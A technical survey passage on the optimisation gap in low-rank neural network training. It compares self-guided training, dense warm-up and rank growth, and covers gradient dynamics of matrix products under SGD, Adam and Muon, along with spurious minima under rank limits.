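| Dense model | Dense | Plain, equal tokens | Self-guided, equal tokens | Plain, equal compute | Self-guided, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
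| 110M | 25.97 | 29.22 | 28.02 | 26.92 | 26.75 |
| 335M | 18.29 | 20.60 | 19.90 | 18.84 | 18.75 |
| 729M | 14.29 | 15.69 | – | 14.76 | 14.66 |
| 1,274M | 12.46 | 13.55 | – | 12.76 | 12.86 |

At the 335M size, self-guided training lowers perplexity from 20.60 to 19.90 on the same number of tokens. This reduces the loss by 0.034 nats, or 29% of the gap to the dense model. At the 110M size, it reduces the loss by 0.042 nats, or 36% of the gap. The plain and self-guided networks have the same shape and rank, so better training can close at least this much of the gap. The plain runs already used spectral initialisation, so the avoidable part of the gap could be larger for naive training.

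However, the self-guided run at the 335M size used about 20% more compute than the plain run on the same tokens. A plain run that used 52% more compute to train on extra text lowered the loss by 0.089 nats. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute between the two plain runs, 20% more compute would have lowered it by about 0.038 nats, slightly more than self-guided training did. The same calculation at the 110M size gives 0.033 nats, slightly less than the 0.042 from self-guided training. Using the extra compute for a temporary dense matrix was therefore about as useful as using it to train on more text.

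The runs at equal compute also suggest that the benefit of self-guided training may be faster learning, which longer training also provides, rather than an escape from a bad solution. In these runs, the plain models trained on more text, while the self-guided models repeated some of their original text at the end. Self-guided training reached slightly lower perplexity at the three smaller sizes, for example 18.75 against 18.84, but higher perplexity at the largest. All four differences are below 0.01 nats and come from single runs.

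Self-guided training lowered the loss of the group's block-diagonal models by almost the same amount, 0.037 nats at the 335M size. Those layers can have full rank, so the benefit is probably not specific to low rank. The method may make any product of two matrices easier to train, or the gain may come from the extra compute. The full-width ResNets showed no consistent difficulty from training a product of matrices, but they are small image networks judged by test accuracy.

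Wei and colleagues also tried two other ways of using dense weights in the first half of training, both at the 110M size. Direct decomposition keeps the feedforward layers dense until the midpoint and then splits them into factors. It reached a perplexity of 28.56, better than the plain model's 29.22 but worse than self-guided training's 28.02. Lowering the rank step by step gave 29.35, no better than the plain model.

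Extra compute can't explain why self-guided training beat direct decomposition, because direct decomposition trains dense layers for half the run and takes about 5% more compute in total. A gradual transition from dense to low-rank weights seems to matter, since the loss jumped when the group decomposed the weights abruptly. But the decomposed model had only half the run to recover, so an earlier switch might have worked better. Janson and colleagues later avoided temporary dense weights by changing the optimiser.

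### Dense warm-up

Two earlier groups switched from dense to low-rank weights much sooner in training. In *Pufferfish*, Wang, Agarwal and Papailiopoulos (2021) wanted to reduce the data that machines exchange when they train a network together. They trained a dense network for about 10% of the epochs (passes over the data), applied a truncated SVD to each layer they wanted to factorise, and trained the factors for the remaining epochs.

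They report that low-rank networks trained from scratch lose significant accuracy, especially on large tasks such as ImageNet, and that their method matches dense networks. But the method also leaves some layers dense throughout, so comparing it with a fully factorised network mixes the effects of a better start and extra capacity. Their test of warm-ups lasting between 2 and 20 epochs avoids this problem because it uses the same partly dense ResNet-50 each time.

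In 2022, Kamalakara and colleagues tried warm-up on language and image models. Their language models followed the GPT-2 design and trained on a billion-word benchmark. The group trained these models with dense weights for 40,000 steps, applied a truncated SVD, and then trained the factors for 200,000 steps. They report a significant improvement over low-rank training from scratch as the models grew wider. However, they present it only in graphs and combined warm-up with Frobenius decay, so it is hard to derive a precise bound on the optimisation gap. A sixth of the steps also used dense layers, which need more compute.

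Warm-up did not help the image classifiers, but they had almost no gap to close. On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet with layers at a fifth of full rank scored 81.35% without warm-up, above the dense network's 81.08%. Warm-ups of 15 to 75 epochs gave between 81.33% and 81.56%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 at half of full rank scored 76.13% without warm-up, compared with 76.39% for the dense network. With warm-up, it scored between 75.96% and 76.29%.

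These results need not contradict *Pufferfish*. Kamalakara and colleagues' low-rank image networks already used spectral initialisation and Frobenius decay, which may solve the same problem as a dense warm-up. If so, adding a warm-up would help little further.

Kamalakara and colleagues also evaluated networks along a straight line between the dense solution and a low-rank one, to compare where different kinds of training end up. They concluded that networks with a dense warm-up end closer to the dense solution than networks trained at low rank from scratch. How training starts therefore influences which solution it finds, although for the image networks the solutions were about equally accurate.

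Some related methods keep the dense weights throughout training and, like LoRA and GaLore, produce dense networks. *PreLoRA* (2025) trains a vision transformer's dense weights together with low-rank additions, then freezes the dense weights and trains only the additions. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) starts from a frozen dense matrix and regularly merges a trained low-rank update into it.

In *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a low-rank ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. In some runs, they allowed full-rank updates during 50 of those epochs. Accuracy was 91.14% with no full-rank epochs, 91.26% when they came first and 91.87% when they ran from epoch 50 to epoch 100. A fully dense network reached 92.23%. But when low-rank training resumes, this method freezes the dense matrix and adds new factors to it. The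 0.73-point gain over purely low-rank training may therefore come from the frozen matrix's additional capacity rather than from better training.

### Letting the rank grow

Training can also start at a very low rank and raise it later. *InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this because theory for simplified linear networks predicts that gradient descent learns the strongest directions first. If that also holds in practice, a network needs few directions early in training, and more can be added as needed.

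The method starts each layer as W₀ + UVᵀ, where W₀ is a frozen random dense matrix and UVᵀ has rank 2. During training, the algorithm computes the singular values of UVᵀ and adds directions until the existing ones account for at least 90% of the variation among the leading singular values. In the efficient version, the rank grows only during the first of 100 epochs. A truncated SVD then replaces the whole sum W₀ + UVᵀ with two factors of the chosen rank, and the remaining 99 epochs are ordinary low-rank training.

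The InRank team applied this to the feedforward layers of GPT-2 models and trained the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also trained networks that had the chosen rank from the start. The table gives test perplexities.

| Model | Average rank | Width | Dense | Fixed rank | Growing rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 254 | 768 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 286 | 1024 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
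| GPT-2 large | 312 | 1280 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.4 |

Growing the rank lowers the test loss by 0.005, 0.015 and 0.019 nats compared with a fixed rank. These gains would be small lower bounds on the optimisation gap if they came from better optimisation, but that is doubtful. The models trained on the same articles 100 times, and the larger dense models did worse on test data than the smallest one, which suggests overfitting. The team attributes the gain to a regularising effect, so the growing-rank models may not have reached a lower training loss.

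If the fixed-rank models started from ordinary random factors, the gain may also come mostly from better initialisation rather than growth. After one epoch, W₀ + UVᵀ is still a random matrix plus a low-rank change, so its truncated SVD is close to spectral initialisation.

### Training at low rank compared with truncating a dense solution

A truncated network gives only an upper limit on L_best(r), and that limit may be far too high. In *LowRankArena* (2026), two SVD-based methods heavily compressed the language model Llama-3.1-8B without further training, raising its perplexity on C4 to 80.94 and 54.36. A method that removes whole parts of the network reached 34.85 at the same size.

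The damage from truncation also depends on the dense weights it starts from. *Low-Rank Prehab* (Qin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned dense networks before compression to bring their weight matrices closer to low rank while preserving performance. The prepared networks lost less performance when truncated.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, by Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, compares truncation with training at the same rank, using linear maps attached to GPT-2 Small. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction read from an internal state differs from the model's final prediction. Each low-rank map keeps the original state and adds a correction of rank r, so the complete map is not low-rank and resembles LoRA more than a low-rank layer.

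The figures given earlier are for the last layer, where training at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank error and truncation to rank 64 gave an error 54% above it. Even a map trained at rank 4 did better than the truncated one, with an error about 40% above full rank. Truncation kept only 59% of the correction's Frobenius energy, so the full-rank solution was far from any rank-64 matrix. Ordinary training still found a good solution of that rank.

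Pettyjohn and colleagues explain this by noting that two maps can be far apart as matrices and still give nearly the same predictions. The maps need to agree only on the states that GPT-2 produces, and only in ways that affect the output layer's predictions.

The remaining difference at rank 64 is small. The rank-64 map's error was 0.043, within the full-rank map's range of 0.039 to 0.049 across three random seeds. But the last layer is a favourable case because its state is already close to the output layer's usual input. Averaged over all 12 layers, the error was 0.600 at rank 64 and 0.543 at full rank. At rank 384, where the low-rank map has as many parameters as the full-rank one, the average was 0.539.

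There is little sign of an optimisation gap here, probably because the problem is much simpler than training a deep network. Everything except the map is frozen, so the map's inputs and target stay fixed throughout training. In a deep low-rank network, each layer's inputs depend on the factors of earlier layers, its gradients pass through the factors of later ones, and all of these change at once. The map also starts by passing the state through unchanged, which already gives a rough prediction. A low-rank layer has no unchanged copy of its input to fall back on, and everything it computes must pass through r directions from the first step. The study therefore gives no lower bound on the optimisation gap in deep networks.

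*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) tests deeper networks, where the starting point matters a great deal. The networks had four layers of width 784 and learned to classify small pictures of clothing. The two low-rank versions had rank 20, twice the number of classes. One started from a carefully chosen subspace and the other from a random one. Both trained for 1,500 epochs with plain gradient descent, using the same settings as the dense network.

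The network with the chosen subspace performed almost identically to the dense one, so lost capacity explains almost none of the shortfall in this case. The network with the random subspace got stuck in a much worse local minimum. The two low-rank networks had the same rank and the same amount of training, and neither used temporary dense weights, so the difference between them is a lower bound on the optimisation gap without the usual confounds.

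It is an easy case for low rank, though, because sorting pictures into ten classes may need only a few directions per layer, while predicting the next token among tens of thousands may need many more. The paper also notes that its training recipe may not be the best one, so a better-trained dense network might outperform the low-rank one. Plain gradient descent on the full dataset also lacks the randomness of ordinary small-batch training, which might have helped the other network escape its poor minimum.

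## Theory of the gradient step on a product of two matrices

The algebra of a single training step helps explain why the starting subspace mattered so much for the two rank-20 clothing classifiers. When gradient descent updates U and V, their product W = UVᵀ changes differently from a dense W. Some changes to W happen faster than others, some cannot happen at first, and their speed depends on how the size of W is divided between U and V.

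### The update equation

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, an m by n matrix with one entry per weight. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes a dense layer's W by −ηG. In a low-rank layer, the chain rule gives a gradient of GV for U and GᵀU for V, so one step produces

U′ = U − ηGV and V′ = V − ηGᵀU.

The new product is

U′V′ᵀ = (U − ηGV)(Vᵀ − ηUᵀG) = UVᵀ − ηGVVᵀ − ηUUᵀG + η²GVUᵀG.

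Since VUᵀ = Wᵀ, the step changes W by

ΔW = −η(GVVᵀ + UUᵀG) + η²GWᵀG.

Kamalakara and colleagues print the same expansion but transpose the wrong matrix in the last term. Their version multiplies two m by n matrices, which is impossible unless W is square.

To first order in η, the step changes the loss by −η(‖GV‖² + ‖UᵀG‖²), where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This change is never positive, so a small enough step on the factors does not raise the loss.

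The η² term matters only for large steps. In a 1 by 1 layer whose factors both equal √σ, one step turns σ into σ(1 − ηg)² = σ − 2ηgσ + η²g²σ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to σ. The last term is negligible while ηg is far below 2. Once ηg exceeds 2, σ grows even though it would have to shrink to lower the loss. The rest of the analysis drops the η² term.

### Strong directions learn faster

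The first-order part is easiest to interpret when the factors are balanced, meaning that UᵀU = VᵀV. Spectral initialisation balances them by setting column i of U to √σᵢ uᵢ and column i of V to √σᵢ vᵢ. Factors that both start near zero are also approximately balanced. When the factors are balanced, UUᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and VVᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ.

The gradient has one component for each pair of an output direction uᵢ and an input direction vⱼ. The step on the factors multiplies that component by σᵢ + σⱼ. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) proved a version of this rule for any number of factors. The table shows the multipliers for a 4 by 4 layer of rank 2 with singular values 4 and 1. In a dense layer, every multiplier would be 1.

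| | v₁ (σ = 4) | v₂ (σ = 1) | v₃ (unused) | v₄ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (σ = 4) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| u₂ (σ = 1) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| u₃ (unused) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u₄ (unused) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal entries govern the singular values. A singular value σ changes at 2σ times the speed it would have in a dense layer. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general theorem that includes this result as a special case. Large singular values therefore grow quickly, and small ones barely change.

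If the factors are wide enough for full rank and all singular values are equal, every multiplier is the same, and the step is an ordinary dense step with a different learning rate. This may be one reason the full-width factored ResNets did about as well as dense ones. A low-rank layer's multipliers can't all be equal, because even when its nonzero singular values all equal σ, the multipliers are a mix of 2σ, σ and 0.

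Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how long the slow start lasts. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are a product of two matrices, and a squared-error loss. When the factors are balanced and their directions already match the target's, each singular value evolves independently. If its target is s, it follows

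dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ),

where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The time to get from σ₀ to half the target is ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s). A dense weight follows dσ/dt = s − σ instead.

Starting from 0.001, a singular value with a target of 1 reaches half its target at time 3.5, and one with a target of 0.1 does so at time 23. With a dense weight, this takes a time of about 0.7 for either target. The delay also depends on the starting value.

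| Starting value | Target 1, half learned at | Target 0.1, half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 23.0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.6 | 34.5 |

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also fitted simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, where the directions did not match at first. It even fitted a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, although they warned that this probably depends on the task.

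A product of two matrices is also slow to shrink singular values it doesn't need. A singular value whose target is zero follows dσ/dt = −2σ² and takes 45 units of time to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, compared with 2.3 for a dense weight. A random start gives the layer r directions, many of them useless, and those that do not turn towards something useful can take up part of the limited rank for a long time.

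One weak direction hardly affects the loss. In the example above, the target of 0.1 accounts for a hundredth as much squared error as the target of 1. The delay matters when a layer needs many weak directions, as layers in language models seem to, since these models compress poorly after normal training. But the delay is temporary, so it should matter less in long runs.

The bias towards strong directions can also be useful. In 2019, Arora and colleagues used products of full-width matrices to fill in the missing entries of a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5. Gradient descent from near zero tended to reach solutions of low effective rank, more strongly with three factors than with two. When few entries were known, the three-factor version recovered the missing ones more accurately. This bias helps when data are scarce and the true matrix has low rank, but much less in language-model training,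 where overfitting is rare and the rank is already limited.

### The overall size of the factors

The product's step also depends on the size of U and V. Wei and colleagues point out that it nearly vanishes when they are small and becomes too large when they are large. The layer's dimensions alone can change the size of the step. Suppose the entries of V are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, which Wei's group used for its dense models. The largest eigenvalue of VVᵀ, which is the most this matrix can stretch the gradient, is then about 0.02²(√n + √r)². This is 0.6 for a width n = 768 and a rank r = 128, and 3.7 for n = 4096 and r = 1024, so a learning rate that suits one layer may be too high or too low for another.

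Wei and colleagues saw both problems in a four-layer language model with low-rank feedforward layers. The loss of the rank-128 version had spikes at a high learning rate and fell much more slowly than the dense model's at a low learning rate. Across their small models, those with lower ranks tended to learn slowly, and those with higher ranks tended to have loss spikes. These results fit the formula but don't rule out other causes.

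Normalisation changes the effect of overall size. If a network rescales a layer's output to a standard size, only the direction of W, W/‖W‖, matters. Khodak and colleagues derived the step for this direction and found the same two terms, GVVᵀ and UUᵀG, divided by ‖W‖². Making the product ten times larger therefore makes the step in direction ten times smaller, compared with a hundred times smaller in a dense layer. The formula applies to the convolutional layers of ResNets but not directly to LLaMA-style models, which normalise a block's input instead of its output. In either case, all the components share the same divisor, so strong components still get larger steps than weak ones.

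### Gradient components that reach neither factor

The four zeros in the table of multipliers mark a more serious restriction. They belong to output directions outside the column space of U, paired with input directions outside the column space of V. Let P and Q be the matrices that project onto these two column spaces. The part of the gradient that pairs unused outputs with unused inputs is

H = (I − P)G(I − Q).

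Because HV = 0 and UᵀH = 0, H contributes nothing to either factor's gradient. Two gradients that differ only in H therefore produce exactly the same step, including its η² term.

The size of H depends on the rank r. If the gradient is isotropic, meaning that its squared size is spread evenly over all pairs of directions, H contains a fraction (1 − r/m)(1 − r/n) of that squared size. In a square layer (m = n), the remaining fraction that reaches the factors is 1 − (1 − r/n)².

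| Rank ratio r/n | Parameters compared with dense | Share of the gradient that reaches the factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.125 | 25% | 23% |
| 0.0625 | 12.5% | 12% |

The figures also apply at the start of naive training, even though real gradients are not isotropic, because two independent random subspaces capture these shares of any fixed gradient on average. The shares can change later, because training moves the subspaces and the gradient changes with them.

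A different optimiser can't remove this restriction. To first order, small changes ΔU and ΔV change the product UVᵀ by (ΔU)Vᵀ + U(ΔV)ᵀ, which can't map an unused input direction to an unused output direction. The restriction comes from the rank limit itself, so it also applies to LORO's updates.

However, the subspaces can rotate. The step U′ = U − ηGV changes U by a multiple of GV, whose columns can lie partly outside U's column space. Once U has tilted towards a new output direction, gradient components that involve this direction begin to affect the factors. Arora and colleagues' equations for the singular vectors include a term for this rotation. With two balanced factors, the speed of rotation does not depend on σ, so a direction with small σ can rotate quickly even though σ grows slowly.

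Suppose the target is a 2 by 2 matrix with singular values 1 and 2, and the layer has rank 1. If the layer has learned the weaker direction perfectly and has no component in the stronger one, the remaining gradient lies entirely in H. The layer therefore never rotates toward the stronger direction, although switching to it would cut the squared error from 4 to 1.

This position is unstable. If both factors tilt slightly towards the stronger direction, the ratio of the new component to the old one grows as eᵗ. A ratio that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 at t = 6.9. If the target's singular values are 1 and 1.1, the ratio grows as e^(0.1t) and takes ten times as long to reach 1.

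Each slow switch between similar directions gains little, but a large layer may need many such switches. This example also does not show that rotation always succeeds in a network with nonlinear layers, where a poor subspace may lead to a local minimum.

A small random start gives the subspaces time to turn before the weights grow large. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) describes earlier results in which a few steps of gradient descent from such a start brought the factors close to the target's strongest directions. After aligning early, however, small factors grow slowly. Larger initial factors avoid this delay but can grow in random directions.

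### The same product from unequal factors

Multiplying U by a number λ and dividing V by λ leaves W unchanged, but the first-order part of the next step becomes

−η(GVVᵀ/λ² + λ²UUᵀG).

For a 1 by 1 layer with equal factors, this multiplies the size of the step by (λ² + 1/λ²)/2. With λ = 10, the step is about 50 times larger, although the network computes the same function.

In a larger layer, rescaling also makes the step uneven. In the 4 by 4 example, the component that pairs u₂ with the unused input v₃ and the component that pairs the unused output u₃ with v₂ both have a multiplier of 1. After rescaling by λ = 10, their multipliers are 100 and 0.01, respectively. The layer now learns quickly to respond to new inputs but very slowly to produce new outputs. If the learning rate has to fall 50-fold to keep the fastest changes stable, the layer learns new output directions 5,000 times more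 slowly than before rescaling.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) treats such rescaling as a possible way to make published models hard to retrain. It shows that, for a product of two square, full-rank matrices, rescaling by λ makes the condition number grow at least in proportion to λ⁴. The condition number is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the loss. When it is high, a learning rate low enough for the steepest direction is too low for the flattest. The multipliers 100 and 0.01 above also differ by a factor of λ⁴.

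Sakamoto and colleagues tested this with 64 by 64 matrices and λ = 100. Stochastic gradient descent diverged at the two higher learning rates they tried. At the lowest, its loss levelled off orders of magnitude above the loss reached with equal factors. Adam converged at every learning rate tried, but more slowly than with equal factors.

Ordinary initialisation produces much milder differences. A common rule sets the variance of each weight to one divided by the number of inputs to its matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 layer of rank 1024, this makes the average eigenvalue of UᵀU four times that of VᵀV. Compared with equal factors, this corresponds to λ = √2 and a step 1.25 times as large. At rank 256, λ = 2 and the step is about twice as large.

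Training alone does not remove even these mild differences. In their scalar equations, Saxe and colleagues show that the difference between the squared factors stays constant as W changes. For matrices, the constant quantity is UᵀU − VᵀV. In practice, it changes only because real steps are not infinitely small, or because of an addition such as weight decay on each factor, which shrinks it.

The symmetry also extends from single numbers to matrices. Wei and colleagues note that replacing U and V with UC and V(C⁻¹)ᵀ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible r by r matrix C.

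### When factorising speeds up training

The uneven multipliers can also help. Arora, Cohen and Hazan argue that factorising a matrix can make training faster. If the weights start near zero, their current value shows where training has moved them. A step that favours strong directions then favours directions in which training has already made progress, much as momentum does. As the weights grow, they also raise the effective learning rate.

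Their main example has two weights with targets y₁ and y₂ and a loss that grows as the fourth power of the error. If y₁ is 10 and y₂ is 1, ordinary gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to keep the first weight from diverging. At that rate, the second weight's error shrinks by at most 2% in the first step and more slowly after that.

The pair of weights can be factorised into a vector times a single number. Once the first weight is near 10, the step for the second is ten times larger than without the factorisation, at the same learning rate. The factorised version needs a learning rate about a third as high to stay stable as the first weight approaches 10, so the second weight still learns roughly three times as fast.

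The argument requires that the factors start balanced and near zero, that the steps are small, and that factorising does not limit what the model can represent. If factorising does limit the model, a faster start might lead to a worse final result. The benefit also depends on the loss.

In 2018, Arora and colleagues trained linear models on a gas-sensor dataset, tuning the learning rate separately for each. With a fourth-power loss, models with two or three factors trained much faster than the single-layer model. With the usual squared error, the factored models trained slightly slower, as Saxe and colleagues had found in 2013. Adam also trained the single-layer model considerably faster than plain gradient descent trained the factored models.

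The same experiments also showed the slow start. With four factors and near-zero initial weights, the loss barely moved for about 65,000 steps, and with eight factors it had not moved after 100,000. Starting each factor near the identity matrix solved the problem. The product in a low-rank layer can't start near the identity, because the identity matrix has full rank.

Arora and colleagues also factorised the dense layers of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. The factorised network had about 15% more parameters but trained considerably faster. They made the factors wide enough to preserve expressiveness, so the result shows that a product is not always harder to train than a single matrix. It is weak evidence about low-rank products, where many of the multipliers are zero.

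### What changes under Adam and Muon

Most of this theory assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so weights with small gradients can still take full-sized steps. In the simplest approximation, every weight moves by the learning rate in the direction opposite its gradient's sign.

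*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) compared several optimisers on products of matrices. With sign steps and two balanced factors, both factors grow at a constant speed, even when they are tiny, so a singular value σ follows dσ/dt = 2√σ until it reaches its target. The table gives the time σ takes to grow from 0.001 to half its target. Only times within a row are comparable, because the learning rate means something different for each kind of step.

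| Weights and type of step | Target 1 | Target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, gradient descent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Factors, gradient descent | 3.5 | 23 |
| Dense, sign steps | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Factors, sign steps | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Sign steps remove the long delay, and the singular value with the weaker target now reaches half its target first. They also remove useless directions quickly. A singular value with a target of zero falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in 0.22 units of time and reaches exactly zero soon afterwards.

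In practice, Adam only partly achieves this, because it adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor to avoid division by zero. Sabanayagam and Lucey show that when gradients are small compared with ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent and has the same slow start.

Their analysis also assumes that each singular direction has its own entries in the factors, but in a real layer each entry usually mixes many directions. If a strong direction dominates an entry's gradient, Adam divides the strong and weak contributions by the same number, so the weak one stays relatively small. Rhee and colleagues cite studies of classification with rare and common classes in which Adam, like gradient descent, learned the rare classes slowly.

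Muon avoids this mixing because it equalises the singular values of each update, regardless of which entries they involve. Rhee and colleagues found that once the factors align with each other and with the target, Muon increases all the useful singular values of the factors at the same rate, so those with smaller targets reach them first. They support this with calculations and simulations, but not a full proof. Sabanayagam and Lucey obtain the same equation for Muon as for sign steps, but their setting excludes factors too thin to reach full rank.

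Adam also reduces the effect of unequal factors without removing it. Rescaling U by λ and V by 1/λ changes the sizes of their gradients, which Adam largely cancels, but the unchanged step in V is still multiplied by the larger U. For a 1 by 1 layer, the step in the product grows by a factor of (λ + 1/λ)/2, which is about 5 for λ = 10, compared with 50 under gradient descent. This agrees with the experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues, in which Adam slowed down but did not diverge. Spectron limits this effect by dividing its updates by the sum of the factors' spectral norms. Janson and colleagues show that this bounds the change in the product.

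None of these optimisers can use H, the part of the gradient that reaches neither factor. Adam and Muon both compute their updates from GV and GᵀU, which don't contain H. They can change how fast the subspaces rotate, but H can't influence the direction of rotation.

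## Theory of local minima under a rank limit

Gradient descent on the factors stops when GV and GᵀU are both zero. The full gradient G can still be nonzero there, because all of it can lie in H, the part that contributes to neither factor's gradient. A dense layer would keep improving at such a point, but a low-rank layer may be stuck.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a saddle point if some small changes lower the loss and others raise it. Training can leave a saddle point, though sometimes only slowly. A spurious minimum is a local minimum with a higher loss than the best network of the same rank, so a run that gets stuck in one adds to the optimisation gap.

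A single dense layer has no spurious minima if its loss is convex, meaning the loss halfway between two matrices is never above the average of their losses. Every point on the straight line from a poor matrix to the best one then has a lower loss than the poor matrix. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, are both convex in the layer's output.

### Squared error is safe

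The smallest low-rank example fits the product of two numbers, u and v, to a target of 1, with loss ½(1 − uv)². At u = v = 0, the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. This point is a saddle because moving both factors to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.49, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.51.

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that in a linear network with one narrow hidden layer, which is equivalent to a single low-rank layer, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum. They assumed equal numbers of inputs and outputs. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), Kawaguchi extended the result to linear networks of any depth and any widths, and proved that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle. His theorem requires inputs that vary in every direction, no more outputs than inputs, and a full-rank matrix of correlations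 between the two. The best dense predictions must also have a different strength in each principal direction. Real data usually meet these conditions.

The 4 by 4 target with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1 shows why the theorem holds. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) prove in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that the rank-2 critical points are the six matrices that keep two of the four directions. The last column gives the number of independent directions in which the loss curves downwards.

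| Singular values kept | Squared error | Ways down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 and 1 | 25 | 4 |

Each way to lower the error replaces a direction the layer has kept with a stronger one it has left out. Srebro and Jaakkola (2003), in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations*, point out that the layer can make this swap gradually, with the error falling throughout. Such a swap is available from every matrix except the best one.

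Depth adds no spurious minima here, but it makes some saddles much flatter. With three factors and a loss of ½(1 − uvw)², the loss falls only with the cube of the distance from the saddle at zero. Gradient descent takes about 98 units of time to raise all three factors from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with about 4 when there are only two factors. Kawaguchi proves that deeper linear networks have such flat saddles, but those with one hidden layer do not.

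### Other convex losses can trap a low-rank layer

These guarantees depend on the form of the loss. Srebro and Jaakkola approximated the matrix with rows (1, 1.1) and (1, −1) by a rank-one matrix, with extra weight on diagonal errors. Equal weights give one minimum. When diagonal errors count double, a calculation from their formulas gives two minima, with weighted squared errors of 2.27 and 2.61.

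A dense layer would reach zero error, so 2.27 is the capacity gap. A run that settles at 2.61 also has an optimisation gap of 0.34, which no small change to its factors can reduce.

Uneven weights cause no trouble if each is a row weight times a column weight, because rescaling the rows and columns then turns the problem back into the unweighted one. For general weights, *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) proves that even the best rank-one approximation is NP-hard to find, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

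Typical cases can still be easy. Srebro and Jaakkola found that gradient methods with a long-range search for the step size usually avoided the bad minima. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly filled in uncertain entries and applied a truncated SVD, sometimes got stuck, but it worked much better when they started at full rank and lowered it step by step. Wei and colleagues later tried reducing rank gradually in a language model and found no benefit.

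Cross-entropy also weights errors unevenly. Near a solution, it acts roughly like a squared error that weights the error in each token's score by p(1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. These weights vary with the token and the context, so they do not generally equal a row weight times a column weight.

Trager and colleagues show that ordinary squared error is a special case. For 3 by 3 matrices restricted to rank one, it generally has three critical points. After almost any linear change of coordinates, the equations for the critical points have 39 solutions, counting complex ones. Some of the random examples they tried had several local minima.

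Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that a linear network has no spurious minima under any differentiable convex loss if its factors are wide enough to produce every matrix, meaning that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. This is consistent with the good results of the full-width factored ResNets, although those networks were nonlinear. The loss must be differentiable, because Laurent and von Brecht also construct a convex loss with a sharp corner under which even a wide linear network has spurious minima.

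### The set of low-rank matrices is curved

The argument for dense layers relies on a straight line between two matrices, but matrices along that line can exceed a rank limit. For example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two. A low-rank layer has to move along a curved surface instead, and the loss may have to rise before the layer reaches a better matrix.

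Trager and colleagues illustrate this by looking for the point on an ellipse closest to a fixed point. Suppose the ellipse is four units wide and two units tall, and the fixed point is half a unit above its centre. The top of the ellipse is closest, at a distance of 0.5. The bottom is 1.5 away, but moving along the ellipse from there in either direction increases the distance at first, so the bottom is a spurious minimum. On a circle of radius one, moving away from the bottom would immediately reduce the distance. Ordinary squared error on low-rank matrices has no spurious minima, like the circle, but a general convex loss can have them, like the ellipse.

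The spurious minima come from the rank limit itself, not from writing the matrix as a product. Trager and colleagues call them "pure" critical points and reserve "spurious" for those that the factorisation creates, which is the reverse of what the usual terminology suggests. They prove that, for a smooth convex loss, the factored problem has bad minima exactly when the loss has them on the set of rank-limited matrices. Therefore, neither rebalancing the factors nor LORO's method of moving along that set can remove a bad minimum. Momentum, noise or a large step might still carry training out of one.

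A layer can be stuck only if σ, the smallest of its r singular values, is large enough. Let L be the largest curvature of the loss with respect to W, and let h be the spectral norm of H. Suppose the weakest direction tilts by a small amount ε towards an unused output and an unused input. This adds a new pair of directions to the product, with strength σε², which lowers the loss by up to hσε². The tilt also disturbs existing outputs and inputs, which raises the loss by at most Lσ²ε². The layer can therefore escape whenever h is greater than Lσ.

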